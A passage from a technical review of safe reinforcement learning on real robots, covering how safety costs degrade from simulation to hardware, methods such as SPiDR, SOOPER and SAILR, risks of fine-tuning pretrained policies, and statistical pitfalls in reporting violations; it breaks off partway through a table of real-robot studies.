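The real error can come close to this bound when a small model error has lasting consequences. For example, an arm might never jam in simulation but have a 0.1% chance per step of jamming on the real robot, after which every step costs 1. Its expected cost is then 0 in simulation and 9.0 on the robot. If a jam instead cost 1 and ended the episode, the expected cost on the robot would be only 0.09.

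The bound is useless for a robot that moves almost deterministically. If the real hand always ends up 1 mm further forward than the simulated one, the two never reach the same state, and $e$ is 1. SPiDR's analysis instead uses the distance $D$ between the predicted and real next states, which gives a possible error of $\gamma L D/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. If a 1 mm difference changes the expected future cost by at most 0.1, and the simulation is off by 1 mm per step, the possible error is again 9.9. During contact $L$ can be very large, because 1 mm may separate a free hand from a collision.

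### Why the reward may survive

When riskier behaviour earns more reward, training pushes the policy towards its safety limit. Suppose a policy in simulation earns a reward of 100 with a safety cost of 9.8, against a budget of 10. If both figures are 5% worse on the robot, the reward is still 95, but the cost is 10.3, which exceeds the budget.

An example by As and colleagues shows that the reward can even rise. A robot makes one choice and then stays in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. With a gap of one percentage point between simulation and reality, and $\gamma=0.99$, the numbers are:

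| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 51% | 52% | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Cautious | 50% | 51% | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The budget is 50.49. Training picks the risky action, which earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the robot, the action earns more reward than expected, so an engineer who looked only at reward would conclude that the transfer had worked. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy can succeed at its task after transfer while still relying on an invalid safety assumption.

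Safety can also transfer better than task performance. The air-hockey policy trained with ATACOM rarely scored when it was first run on the real table, but its constraint violations stayed close to zero in later evaluations there. ATACOM enforces constraints using a known model of the arm, whereas scoring probably depended more on details that were wrong in the simulator.

### Friction, mass and contact

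A floor more slippery than the simulated one has the same effect as the worn brakes in the cart example, because the robot needs more distance to stop than its policy learned to allow. A robot 20% heavier than its model also needs 20% more distance to stop when its motors do the braking, and it carries 20% more energy into any collision at a given speed.

Contact forces depend on stiffness, which is hard to measure. In the collision model for contact with people, a 3 kg arm that hits a fixed socket at 0.1 m/s produces a peak force of 12 newtons if the contact stiffness is 5 N/mm and 24 newtons if it is 20 N/mm. A policy could therefore respect a 20-newton limit in simulation and exceed it on every real impact.

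The way a simulator computes contact adds another error. *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (2024) reports that its physics engine's method of calculating contact points significantly affects forces and speeds, and concludes that developers need to tune the physics before building a safety reward for real use. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which teaches robot policies when to abstain from acting, calls the transfer of simulated force thresholds to real robots its central open question.

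Simulators can also report too many violations. Many simulators use simplified collision shapes that extend beyond an object's visible surface, so they can record contact between objects that are visibly apart. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a safety filter in simulation, found real overlap in 89% of the collisions recorded without the filter but in only 41% of those recorded with it.

### Delays

A policy trained without delay learns to act as if each observation shows the effect of its last command. If the observation arrives late, it shows the hand farther from the socket than it really is, so the policy pushes again and adds to the force.

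In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured these delays before training a policy for a 16-joint robot hand. They played the same joint movements on the real and simulated hands, then shifted the recordings in time until they matched. This gave them separate delays for the joint readings, the commands and the camera, and they built these delays into the simulator. They also fitted a model of the motors and their friction to data from a single motor on a test bench.

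Delay is one suspected cause of the lost safety in a study that reports safety both in simulation and on a robot. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive around obstacles, with a constraint on the cost of the worst episodes. They then ran it 500 times in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation.

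| Measure | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States rated safe, all episodes | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| States rated safe, episodes with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the simulated rate varied by 4.9 percentage points between training runs. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and actuation delays. The robot also changed, from a simulated TurtleBot3 to a real Clearpath Jackal.

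Their overall safety score hardly changed, and they take this as evidence that the safety margins carried over. But the score is based on checking, for each visited state, whether small sensor errors could cause a collision within one control interval, using a simple motion model without delays. Most states in a typical run are probably far from any obstacle, so such a score can stay above 99% even when one run in twelve ends in a collision.

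### Camera images

Simulated images differ from real ones in lighting, texture and noise. Chuang and colleagues trained one version of their policy to use object positions from a motion-capture system and another to use a depth camera on the wrist. To prepare the camera version for real images, they added noise and missing pixels to the simulated images and randomly varied the camera's position. On the real hand, each version attempted 1,200 target poses without a safety filter. The motion-capture version dropped the object 16 times and the camera version 88 times. Image errors explain only part of the difference, since fingers can also hide the object from the camera.

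A safety filter trained entirely in simulation still helped on the real robot hand. With motion capture, it reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With the camera, it reduced drops only from 88 to 46.

A critic's estimates can be wrong in a new scene even if all its data came from the real robot, as Shithil and Liu found when they changed the setup of their USB task.

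### A critic trained on another policy

A critic trained in a perfect simulator can still be misleading, because its estimates are specific to the policy that generated its training data. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its critic on data from the policy that the critic will monitor, with random disturbances that push the simulated humanoid towards danger. The paper then uses the critic to predict falls and collisions on a real humanoid.

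Yang and colleagues point out that the mismatch that made Recovery RL's critic too cautious on the real A1 can also make a critic too lax. For example, if a critic learns from a policy that is meant to fail and always does so by diving forwards, its training data will include few of the sideways slips that a robot learning to walk is likely to make.

### Training across randomized simulators

Domain randomization, the usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap, trains one policy in many simulators with different friction, mass, motor strength and other settings. The simplest safe version keeps the average cost across simulators within the budget, but the policy can still exceed the budget in some of them. For example, suppose a policy has a cost of 4 on a grippy floor and 16 on a slippery one, and both floors are equally common in training. The policy meets a budget of 10 on average, but a robot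 on the slippery floor exceeds it by 60%.

Widening the range of simulator settings exposes the policy to more extreme conditions, but may also make it move more cautiously everywhere. Widening doesn't help if no setting reproduces the real behaviour. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a model that left out the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in a simulator that included them. The policy still broke its constraint when they widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

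### Tightening the limits

Designers can also train with a smaller budget than the robot has to meet. In the worst case from the first example, the gap can add 9.9, so a real budget of 10 would require a simulated budget of 0.1, and there may be few useful policies that satisfy it.

On a real race car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the car, but not enough to meet the constraint. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint. A smaller budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including in states that the simulator models well.

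*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) lowers the torque limits while a policy adapts to the real robot, on the assumption that a safety violation at lower torque does less damage. The robot may then be too weak for parts of its task until the limits rise.

### Charging a cost for simulator uncertainty

SPiDR adds caution only where the randomized simulators disagree. At each training step, several of them predict the next state from the same state and action. The method then replaces the cost with

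$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the quantities in the state, and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution.

Suppose four simulators predict that a car in a fast turn will slide sideways at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s. The variance is 0.0125, so with $\lambda=45$ it adds 0.56 to the step's penalty. On a slow, straight stretch the predictions might be 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 m/s, which adds less than 0.01. The policy learns to avoid the fast turn but can drive normally on the straight.

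As and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation on two robots. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with faster collisions counting more heavily against the safety constraint. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met both constraints in simulation but clearly violated both on the robots, while those trained with SPiDR met them in both settings. The Go1 result held with a second learning algorithm.

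The extra caution did not reduce performance much in these tests. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward on transfer. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the other policy often overshot the goal. These deployment tests are good evidence of safer transfer on two tasks, but they had too few trials to rule out rare failures.

SPiDR still needs some tuning on the robot. As and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, but one that is too large makes the policy needlessly cautious.

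SPiDR's safety proof assumes that the real robot is close to the simulated ones and that the simulators' predictions differ enough. If all the simulators make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the penalty is almost zero. SPiDR was nevertheless the only method to stay within the safety budget in the race-car test, where the simulators left out tyre forces. Perhaps the penalty made the car slower in general, which would also protect it from errors that all the simulators shared.

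### Recalibrating thresholds on robot data

Engineers can keep a critic trained in simulation and change only the threshold at which it intervenes. One method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold at the lowest risk score the critic gave to any of $n$ recorded unsafe situations. If the next unsafe situation comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it falls below all the others, so that the critic fails to intervene, is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 5% for 19 examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle to keep the rate of missed alarms below $\epsilon$ with as few as $1/\epsilon$ examples.

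The 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected. For any one set of 19, there is a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) that the true rate of missed alarms is above 5%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found in its experiments that the average met the guarantee but many individual predictors did not. To be 95% confident in a single threshold, the engineers would need 59 unsafe examples, which may mean 59 failures on the real robot.

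Recalibration can also make the robot too cautious. If one real failure received a risk score of only 0.2, the threshold has to drop to 0.2, and the robot then rejects every safe action with a higher score.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained a failure detector in simulation and set its thresholds with data from a real Franka arm. This detector did better than one that used only the smaller set of real data. However, the detectors did not always perform well enough to be useful. The table shows F1 scores for detectors trained and calibrated on real data. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

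| Robot policy | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.81 | 0.77 |

These detectors also predict whether the robot will fail its task, so they could miss an arm that completes the task with excessive force. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when the robot encounters changes that were not in the calibration data.

If a critic gives dangerous actions lower risk scores than safe ones, adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, and data from the robot must be used to correct other parts of the system. *SafeAPT* (2022) trains many policies in simulation, then uses trials on the robot to choose among them, with a separate model to predict which are safe. Wendl and colleagues instead continue training on the robot, starting from a policy cautious enough to allow for the simulator's errors.

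## Starting from a conservative policy and improving it on the robot

A robot that starts with a conservative policy, called a policy prior, can do its task safely, though poorly, from the first episode. Training then searches for a better policy. The robot departs from the prior only while the safety cost so far, plus the predicted cost of letting the prior finish, stays within the safety budget. Wendl and colleagues developed this idea into a method called SOOPER. Unlike most recovery policies, the prior also pursues the task, so when it takes over, the robot loses some reward but keeps working toward the goal.

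### How SOOPER decides who drives

Suppose a small race car has to reach a goal behind some tyres, and the prior takes a slow, wide route around them. SOOPER works as follows:

1. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state, the reward and the cost from all the data so far. The networks' disagreement, $\sigma_n$, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
2. A critic estimates what it would cost to take action $a$ now and let the prior $\hat\pi$ drive from then on. It adds a charge wherever the networks disagree:
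$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$
3. During the episode, the car keeps a running sum of the discounted cost so far, $C_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k$.
4. Before each action, it computes
$$\Phi=C_t+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$
If $\Phi<d$, the car executes the task policy's action. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.

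Suppose the budget is 5, the discount is 0.99, and the car's running sum is 1.8 at step 50, where $\gamma^t$ is 0.605.

| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Charge for uncertainty | $\Phi$ | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | task policy |
| Tight turn | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | prior |
| Tight turn, after more data | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | task policy |

The predicted cost is the same in all three rows. The prior blocks the tight turn only because the model has too little data on it, and the robot can collect that data on slightly easier turns that pass the check.

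Discounting makes the rule lenient late in an episode. At step 300, the uncertain tight turn would add only 0.3 to the sum and easily pass.

### Practising in the model

The task policy trains on imagined drives inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. Whenever $\Phi$ reaches the budget, the imagined drive ends, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior would still have earned. If that estimate is 6, a manoeuvre that stays within the budget and earns 9 from that point is better than one that triggers a takeover. The policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers wherever it can safely do better than the prior.

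When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in two simulated tasks, costs stayed high because the policy got no feedback about triggering the prior. With the early endings, the prior took over less often as training went on.

The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks' predictions differ. Without it, training could get stuck, because the pessimistic forecast may at first rate the best policy as unsafe, and a policy trained only to maximize reward may never collect the data that would show the best policy is safe.

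A good prior policy speeds up learning as well as protecting the robot. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and started from a policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER learned the harder task faster than a method that started from the same policy but braked whenever it detected danger. Policies trained from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

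### What the proof needs

The proof shows that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. It assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with a known bound on their RKHS norm (a measure of complexity that also causes problems in safe Bayesian optimization), and a model whose confidence intervals contain the true dynamics.

Above all, the prior policy must be safe on the real system. If it steers the real robot into tyres, switching to it early does not help, and SOOPER has no other fallback. Engineers can train a cautious prior with a method such as SPiDR, but whether it is cautious enough depends on the real robot.

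The proof also needs a very large charge for uncertainty:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{D})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $D$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ the width of the confidence interval, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\bar C$ a bound that is at least the largest cost per step. With $D=6$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\bar C=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is about 6,800. A disagreement of just 0.001 at one step would then add 6.8 to the forecast, more than the entire budget in the example, and the prior would almost always drive.

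In practice, engineers have to choose a workable $\lambda$. On a simulated cart with a pole, higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while lower values earned more reward. SOOPER also met its constraints in simulation when random disturbances changed each action by up to a quarter of its maximum, although the priors had been trained without them. This is encouraging because such noise violates the proof's assumptions.

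### On a real race car

Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled car on hardware. The car made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in the motors and the motion-capture system. The prior came from a physics-based simulator. Across five random seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout training.

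This training took place on the robot with cost recorded at every stage, which is rare in this field. But the published curves show only the mean and standard error over the five runs, which can hide a single run that exceeds the budget. For example, if the budget is 5 and four runs have a cost of 1 while the fifth has a cost of 8, the mean is 2.4 and the standard error is 1.4. The top of the error band is then 3.8, still well below the budget.

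Each step in contact with a tyre adds the car's kinetic energy to the cost, and each step outside the arena adds 1. A gentle bump therefore adds little, and a car can touch tyres while staying within the cost limit. That is reasonable for a toy car, but less so for a robot among people.

In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on real data. They recorded 25,000 steps of driving and used them to train a cautious policy offline, with penalties on reward and cost where the model was uncertain. Starting from this prior, SOOPER again improved the reward and met the constraint on average over five runs. The experiment still depended on a simulator, because the car was running the earlier simulator-trained policy when the data was recorded.

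### SAILR and ActSafe

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, an earlier method that compares each action with what a backup policy $\mu$ would do. The backup takes over when

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta,$$

where $\bar Q$ estimates the risk of a later failure if the backup takes over after the next action. Suppose $\eta=0.05$ and the car is on ice, where the backup itself has a 30% risk of crashing. SAILR allows an action with a 32% risk, since handing over would hardly help. On dry ground, where the backup's risk is 1%, it blocks an action with a risk of 10%. A safety critic with a fixed threshold of 20% would do the opposite in both cases.

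SAILR's proof requires only that the backup be safe from the starting states. If the risk estimates are sufficiently pessimistic, the training policy's risk can exceed the backup's estimated risk by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. But with $\eta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to 1%, $\eta$ would have to be 0.0001.

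Each takeover ends the episode from the learner's point of view and gives a reward of −1, so an ordinary algorithm can learn to avoid takeovers. In simulation, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO or a Lagrangian method. One version, which used a simple height rule on a running robot, had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule blocked every action in some states. In such states the policy has no permitted action to learn, and reward earned earlier can outweigh the penalty.

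Unlike SOOPER, SAILR keeps no running sum, so a robot that has been careful so far gets no extra room later.

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) checks safety before each episode. It starts from a set of policies known to be safe and considers only policies that meet the budget under every model that still fits the data. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and picks the policy that should reveal the most about the dynamics, which enlarges the safe set. It pursues reward only after those episodes. SOOPER's bonus merges these two phases, so the robot works on its task while it explores.

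With a Gaussian process model, ActSafe had no safety violations over ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, while a version without pessimism was unsafe. The tasks with camera images are weaker evidence about safe exploration because the neural networks first needed 200,000 steps of data, collected without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. At ten steps per second, that would take more than five hours on a robot. As and colleagues suggest collecting such data under supervision, but the supervisor would then have to prevent unsafe behaviour.

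### How fine-tuning erases caution

A common, simpler alternative is to load a pretrained policy and let an ordinary learner update it on the robot, without keeping a separate copy as a fallback. Any cautious behavior is then stored only in the weights being trained, so training can erase it.

*Policy Decorator* (2024) shows how quickly those weights can degrade. In simulation, an arm had learned to place a red cube on a green one. Its policy was then updated using a critic with random initial weights. After 100 updates, the arm could still grasp the cube but no longer place it precisely, and after 200 it struggled even to grasp it. Since only success was rewarded, the arm then received almost no reward from which to relearn the skill.

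An untrained critic's value estimates are arbitrary and may favor a fast approach to a socket over a slow one, so the same process could presumably turn a gentle policy into a rough one within minutes.

Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that with many methods the policy either gets worse at the start of fine-tuning or barely learns. Their method allows more exploration only when measured performance is good enough. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) distinguishes "unlearning", an early drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", after which recovery is nearly impossible. On a robot, even a temporary drop can cause physical damage.

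These studies measured task performance. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) provides direct evidence about safety. It fine-tuned safe policies using a Lagrange multiplier, but offline training doesn't provide a matching starting value for the multiplier. In a simulated task, a badly chosen starting value led to significant violations, even though the policy had been trained for safety.

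Several methods help preserve the pretrained behaviour. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes letting the unchanged policy collect data before the first update, and penalizing actions that the data do not cover. Another option is to keep imitating recorded behaviour, but this can fail if the original recordings are no longer available. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that the policy then imitates its own narrow recent experience and rapidly loses what it learned beforehand. Freezing a copy of the pretrained policy avoided this. SOOPER also keeps its prior separate from the task policy, so a bad update cannot damage the fallback.

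Staying cautious can reduce reward, however. *FOSP* (2024) starts from a policy trained offline for safety. In its simulated tasks, a method that learned entirely online earned more reward but had more safety violations.

### Fine-tuning large pretrained models on robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns mainly from human demonstrations, which makes it a natural policy prior. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) noted that reinforcement learning on VLAs had mostly been done in simulation, partly because exploration on real robots could be unsafe. Several groups have now done it on physical robots.

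Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze the VLA and trained a small network to adjust its movements. The network receives the VLA's proposal $\tilde a$ and learns to choose an action $a$ that maximizes

$$Q(s,a)-\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2 .$$

The robot first runs the VLA alone, so that the critic starts with data from competent behaviour. The small network then controls only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, and a person can take over at any time. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the method made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. The tasks were driving a screw, fastening a zip tie and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable.

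In tests on the Ethernet task, removing the anchoring penalty hurt performance more than any other change. Hiding the VLA's proposal from the network let exploration drift early and caused significantly more failures during training, though the final policy was about as good.

A penalty still doesn't cap how far the robot departs from the VLA's proposal. If the critic's estimate rises by $g$ per unit of departure, the best departure is $g/2\beta$, so a critic that overestimates the slope tenfold makes the robot depart ten times as far.

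*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a hard limit instead. A small "edit policy" can change each component of the VLA's action by at most a fixed amount, and the robot executes whichever candidate, edited or not, has the highest estimated value. The VLA also keeps training, so the permitted range can shift. People intervened often at first and eventually not at all.

The method succeeded in all 30 trials on each of eight tasks after an average of 19 minutes of robot data. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends it to four fast tasks, including balancing a ball, by accounting for the time a large model takes to respond.

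The entire model can also be updated on the robot's experience. To train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) alternated between collecting data on the robot and retraining offline. They labelled each recorded action by whether it led to a better result than expected, trained the model to reproduce actions given their labels, and then used the "better" label to make it produce good actions. This keeps the model close to actions that a person or an earlier policy has already executed. They restarted each round of training from the pretrained model, because continuing from the latest version risked gradual drift. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

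*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relied more on people, who replayed demonstrations, returned the robot to difficult situations and guided its exploration. The success rate on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

All these systems keep exploration close to familiar behaviour, but that doesn't guarantee it stays within a safety budget. The main results are success rates, speed and training time, which would not show whether the robot used excessive force. In the Ethernet task of Xu and colleagues, the trained policy learned to press on the connector and wiggle it when the first attempt failed, though no demonstration had shown this. The motion made insertion faster and may be harmless, but the reward would have been the same if it slowly wore out the socket.

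*SafeDojo* (2026) includes an explicit cost, but it trains its VLA inside a learned video model of the world. When deployed on a real Franka arm, it had the highest average rate of safe successes across five tasks.

A VLA could in principle serve as SOOPER's prior. But the models Dong and colleagues started from failed in about a third of their attempts, and SOOPER's guarantee would require evidence that such failures do little harm.

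## Measuring and reporting safety during training

A success rate does not measure the harm a robot does while attempting a task. In *SafeDojo*'s deployment test, a Franka arm succeeded in 76% of its attempts but did so without breaking a safety limit in only 70%, so about one success in 13 was unsafe. Neither rate shows whether the failed attempts were safe. A robot that is still learning fails far more often, and researchers record those failures in very different ways.

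### The measures in use

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total violations | Every violation in a training run | Length of the run, severity |
| Violations per hour or episode | The total divided by robot time or attempts | When they happened, severity |
| Severity | Peak force, impact energy or repair cost | How often violations happen, damage that no sensor detects |
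| Worst episode | The highest cost in any episode | How common bad episodes are |
| Average cost | The mean cost per episode | Rare but very bad episodes |
| Human interventions | Each time a person takes over or resets the robot | Failures the robot recovers from alone |
| Emergency stops | Each time a person or a hardware limit halts the robot | Harm that does not trigger a stop |
| Success-to-violation ratio | Successes per violation | Number and severity of violations |

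Even a simple total depends on where one violation ends and the next begins. In their USB experiment, Shithil and Liu count a continuous stretch of failure as one violation unless the robot is reset and fails again. Li and colleagues count every failing state-action pair. If an arm that makes ten decisions per second presses too hard for four seconds, the total is 1 under the first rule and 40 under the second.

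The number of violations per hour depends partly on how fast the robot works. After 175 minutes of training in one session, Shithil and Liu's arm needed 7.6 seconds per cycle, while an arm with an older type of safety critic needed 11.4 seconds. Without pauses, the arms would make 474 and 316 attempts per hour, respectively. Five violations per hour would mean that 1.1% of the faster arm's attempts were unsafe, compared with 1.6% of the slower arm's. The timing of violations also matters, because fifteen in the first ten minutes suggest that the policy has since learned to avoid them, whereas fifteen spread evenly over three hours suggest that it has not.

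An average cost can include severity, like the kinetic-energy cost Wendl and colleagues used for their race car. But the average alone doesn't show whether the car had one hard crash or many light touches.

Reported maximums need a similar check, because they may be maximums of averages. In their simulated comparisons, Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost recorded during training, but each recorded value is an average over 128 episodes. If one of those episodes had a cost of 500 and the rest had none, the recorded value would be about 3.9.

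Human interventions are easy to count, but the count measures human effort as much as safety. Ha and colleagues report almost no manual resets for Minitaur on flat ground, but the robot stood up by itself after falling. If it fell about 40 times per run, as it did in simulation, it would spend at least eight minutes getting up, even in a run with no interventions.

The number of emergency stops depends on where engineers set the limits that trigger them, and a stop can itself do harm. On the four-legged HoneyBadger robot, safety stops near the joint limits led to falls.

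### The same ratio with ten times the damage

Thananjeyan and colleagues combine performance and safety in a single number, the success-to-violation ratio:

$$\frac{\text{successes so far}+1}{\text{violations so far}+1}.$$

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. They tuned every method in their comparison to maximize this ratio.

Suppose two arms, each with an effective mass of 3 kg, both have 99 successes and 9 collisions. Both ratios are 10. The first arm collides at 0.1 m/s, with 0.015 joules of kinetic energy each time, and the second at 0.32 m/s, with 0.15 joules. If damage grows in proportion to impact energy, the second arm does ten times as much damage.

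The ratio also doesn't show how many violations occurred. A run with 999 successes and 99 violations has the same ratio of 10, but eleven times as many violations as either arm.

One safety measure is the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. Researchers can raise this ratio just by training for longer. After 20 successes and 20 violations, it is 1. If the robot then succeeds 189 more times without a violation, it rises to 10, although the early damage is still there. The ratio can also favor a robot that does nothing. A robot that never moves has a ratio of 1, which is better than the 0.5 of a robot with 9 successes and 19 violations.

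Thananjeyan and colleagues plot successes and violations separately, which shows how many of each occurred but not how severe the violations were. Their reward curves exclude episodes with a violation, so the curves show only how well the robot did when it stayed safe.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes 50 episodes without a violation. If each episode independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{50}$. The largest $p$ that still gives this record at least a 5% chance is

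$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\% .$$

If no violations occur in 50 episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true violation rate is still about 6%. With no violations, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. A single violation in the 50 episodes would raise it to about 9%.

Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. With episodes of up to 12 seconds, as in the USB task, that is about one hour and ten hours of robot time respectively, not counting resets. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, but it changes during training.

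The same reasoning applies to violations per hour. Yang and colleagues report that their A1 went 45 minutes without a fall. If falls occur independently and at a constant rate, that result is compatible with up to four falls per hour. In their catwalk comparison with Recovery RL, neither method caused a fall in the first batch of data, but that batch had only ten trajectories, so the true rate for each method could be as high as 26% of trajectories.

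Episodes in the same training run are not independent, because they share a policy and a workspace and often repeat the same mistake. Suppose one run in five learns a behavior that causes a violation in 30% of its episodes, while the other runs have no violations. The overall violation rate is 6%. If episodes were independent, the chance of 50 in a row without a violation would be 4.5%. For 50 episodes from a single run, it is 80%, because most runs never learn the behavior.

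Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of episodes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of episodes, $m$ the number per run and $\rho$ the correlation between episodes in the same run. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.26, so 50 episodes from one run are worth about four independent ones. More episodes from the same run hardly help. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run, researchers would need 14 runs, and experiments on real robots rarely have more than five.

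A few runs can still reveal a large difference. Shithil and Liu's method averaged 15 unsafe events per session over three sessions, with a standard deviation of 4. The older type of critic averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation is roughly normal, the 95% confidence intervals for these averages are about 5 to 25 and 28 to 42. They don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real. But the three sessions used the same demonstrations, recovery policy and thresholds, so the intervals don't show how much the result would vary if another laboratory prepared everything from scratch.

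### How operators change the count

When a person watching the robot takes over in time to prevent a violation, the violation count falls even though the policy is no safer. Suppose a policy gets into 20 dangerous situations per session. An alert operator catches 15 of them, which leaves 5 violations, while a tired operator catches only 5, which leaves 15. If a paper reports only violations, the same policy looks three times as safe with the alert operator.

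Adding interventions to violations gives 20 in both cases, but only if people step in only to prevent accidents. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, people also guided the robot's exploration, and their help improved sample efficiency by 50%. Counting all this help as prevented accidents would overstate the danger.

*BEE* (2026), a method for fine-tuning large robot models, learns from how people correct the robot. A separate model predicts how a person would correct a proposed action, and how consistent that correction would be along each dimension of the action. Training then constrains the policy more tightly where corrections are consistent. BEE had the lowest rate of human intervention on all three of its real-world tasks. This is good evidence that it saves effort but weaker evidence about safety, since an operator may step in because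 a part is a millimetre out of place rather than because something is about to break.

Some interventions may also fail to prevent a violation, or even cause one. *ROVE* (2026), which fine-tunes models for humanoid robots, notes that a humanoid's body and hands are hard to control remotely, so corrections after a near-failure are often hesitant, inefficient or mistaken.

A count of human interventions can also miss automatic takeovers. In the eight-minute USB experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the supervisor with geometric rules, and the arm replayed part of a successful demonstration when it got stuck. A count of falls can miss takeovers too. Both methods had zero falls in the catwalk comparison, although Recovery RL used its recovery policy far more often.

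### Ten studies of training on real robots

The table is not exhaustive. "Not reported" means the paper gives no figure. A dash means the table has no entry, though the paper may still contain the information. The last column shows whether the count includes violations that happened beforehand, while researchers gathered data or tuned the safety method.

| Study | Robot and task | Time and runs | Unsafe event | Count | Human interventions | Preparation included? |
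|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu, 2026 | Franka arm, USB insertion | 3 runs of 3 hours | Entering a keep-out region or excessive force | 15 per run on average | Not reported | No |
| Wendl and colleagues, 2026 | Race car, simulated prior | 5 runs, hours not reported | Touching a tyre or leaving the arena | Not reported, only average cost | Not reported | No robot data needed |
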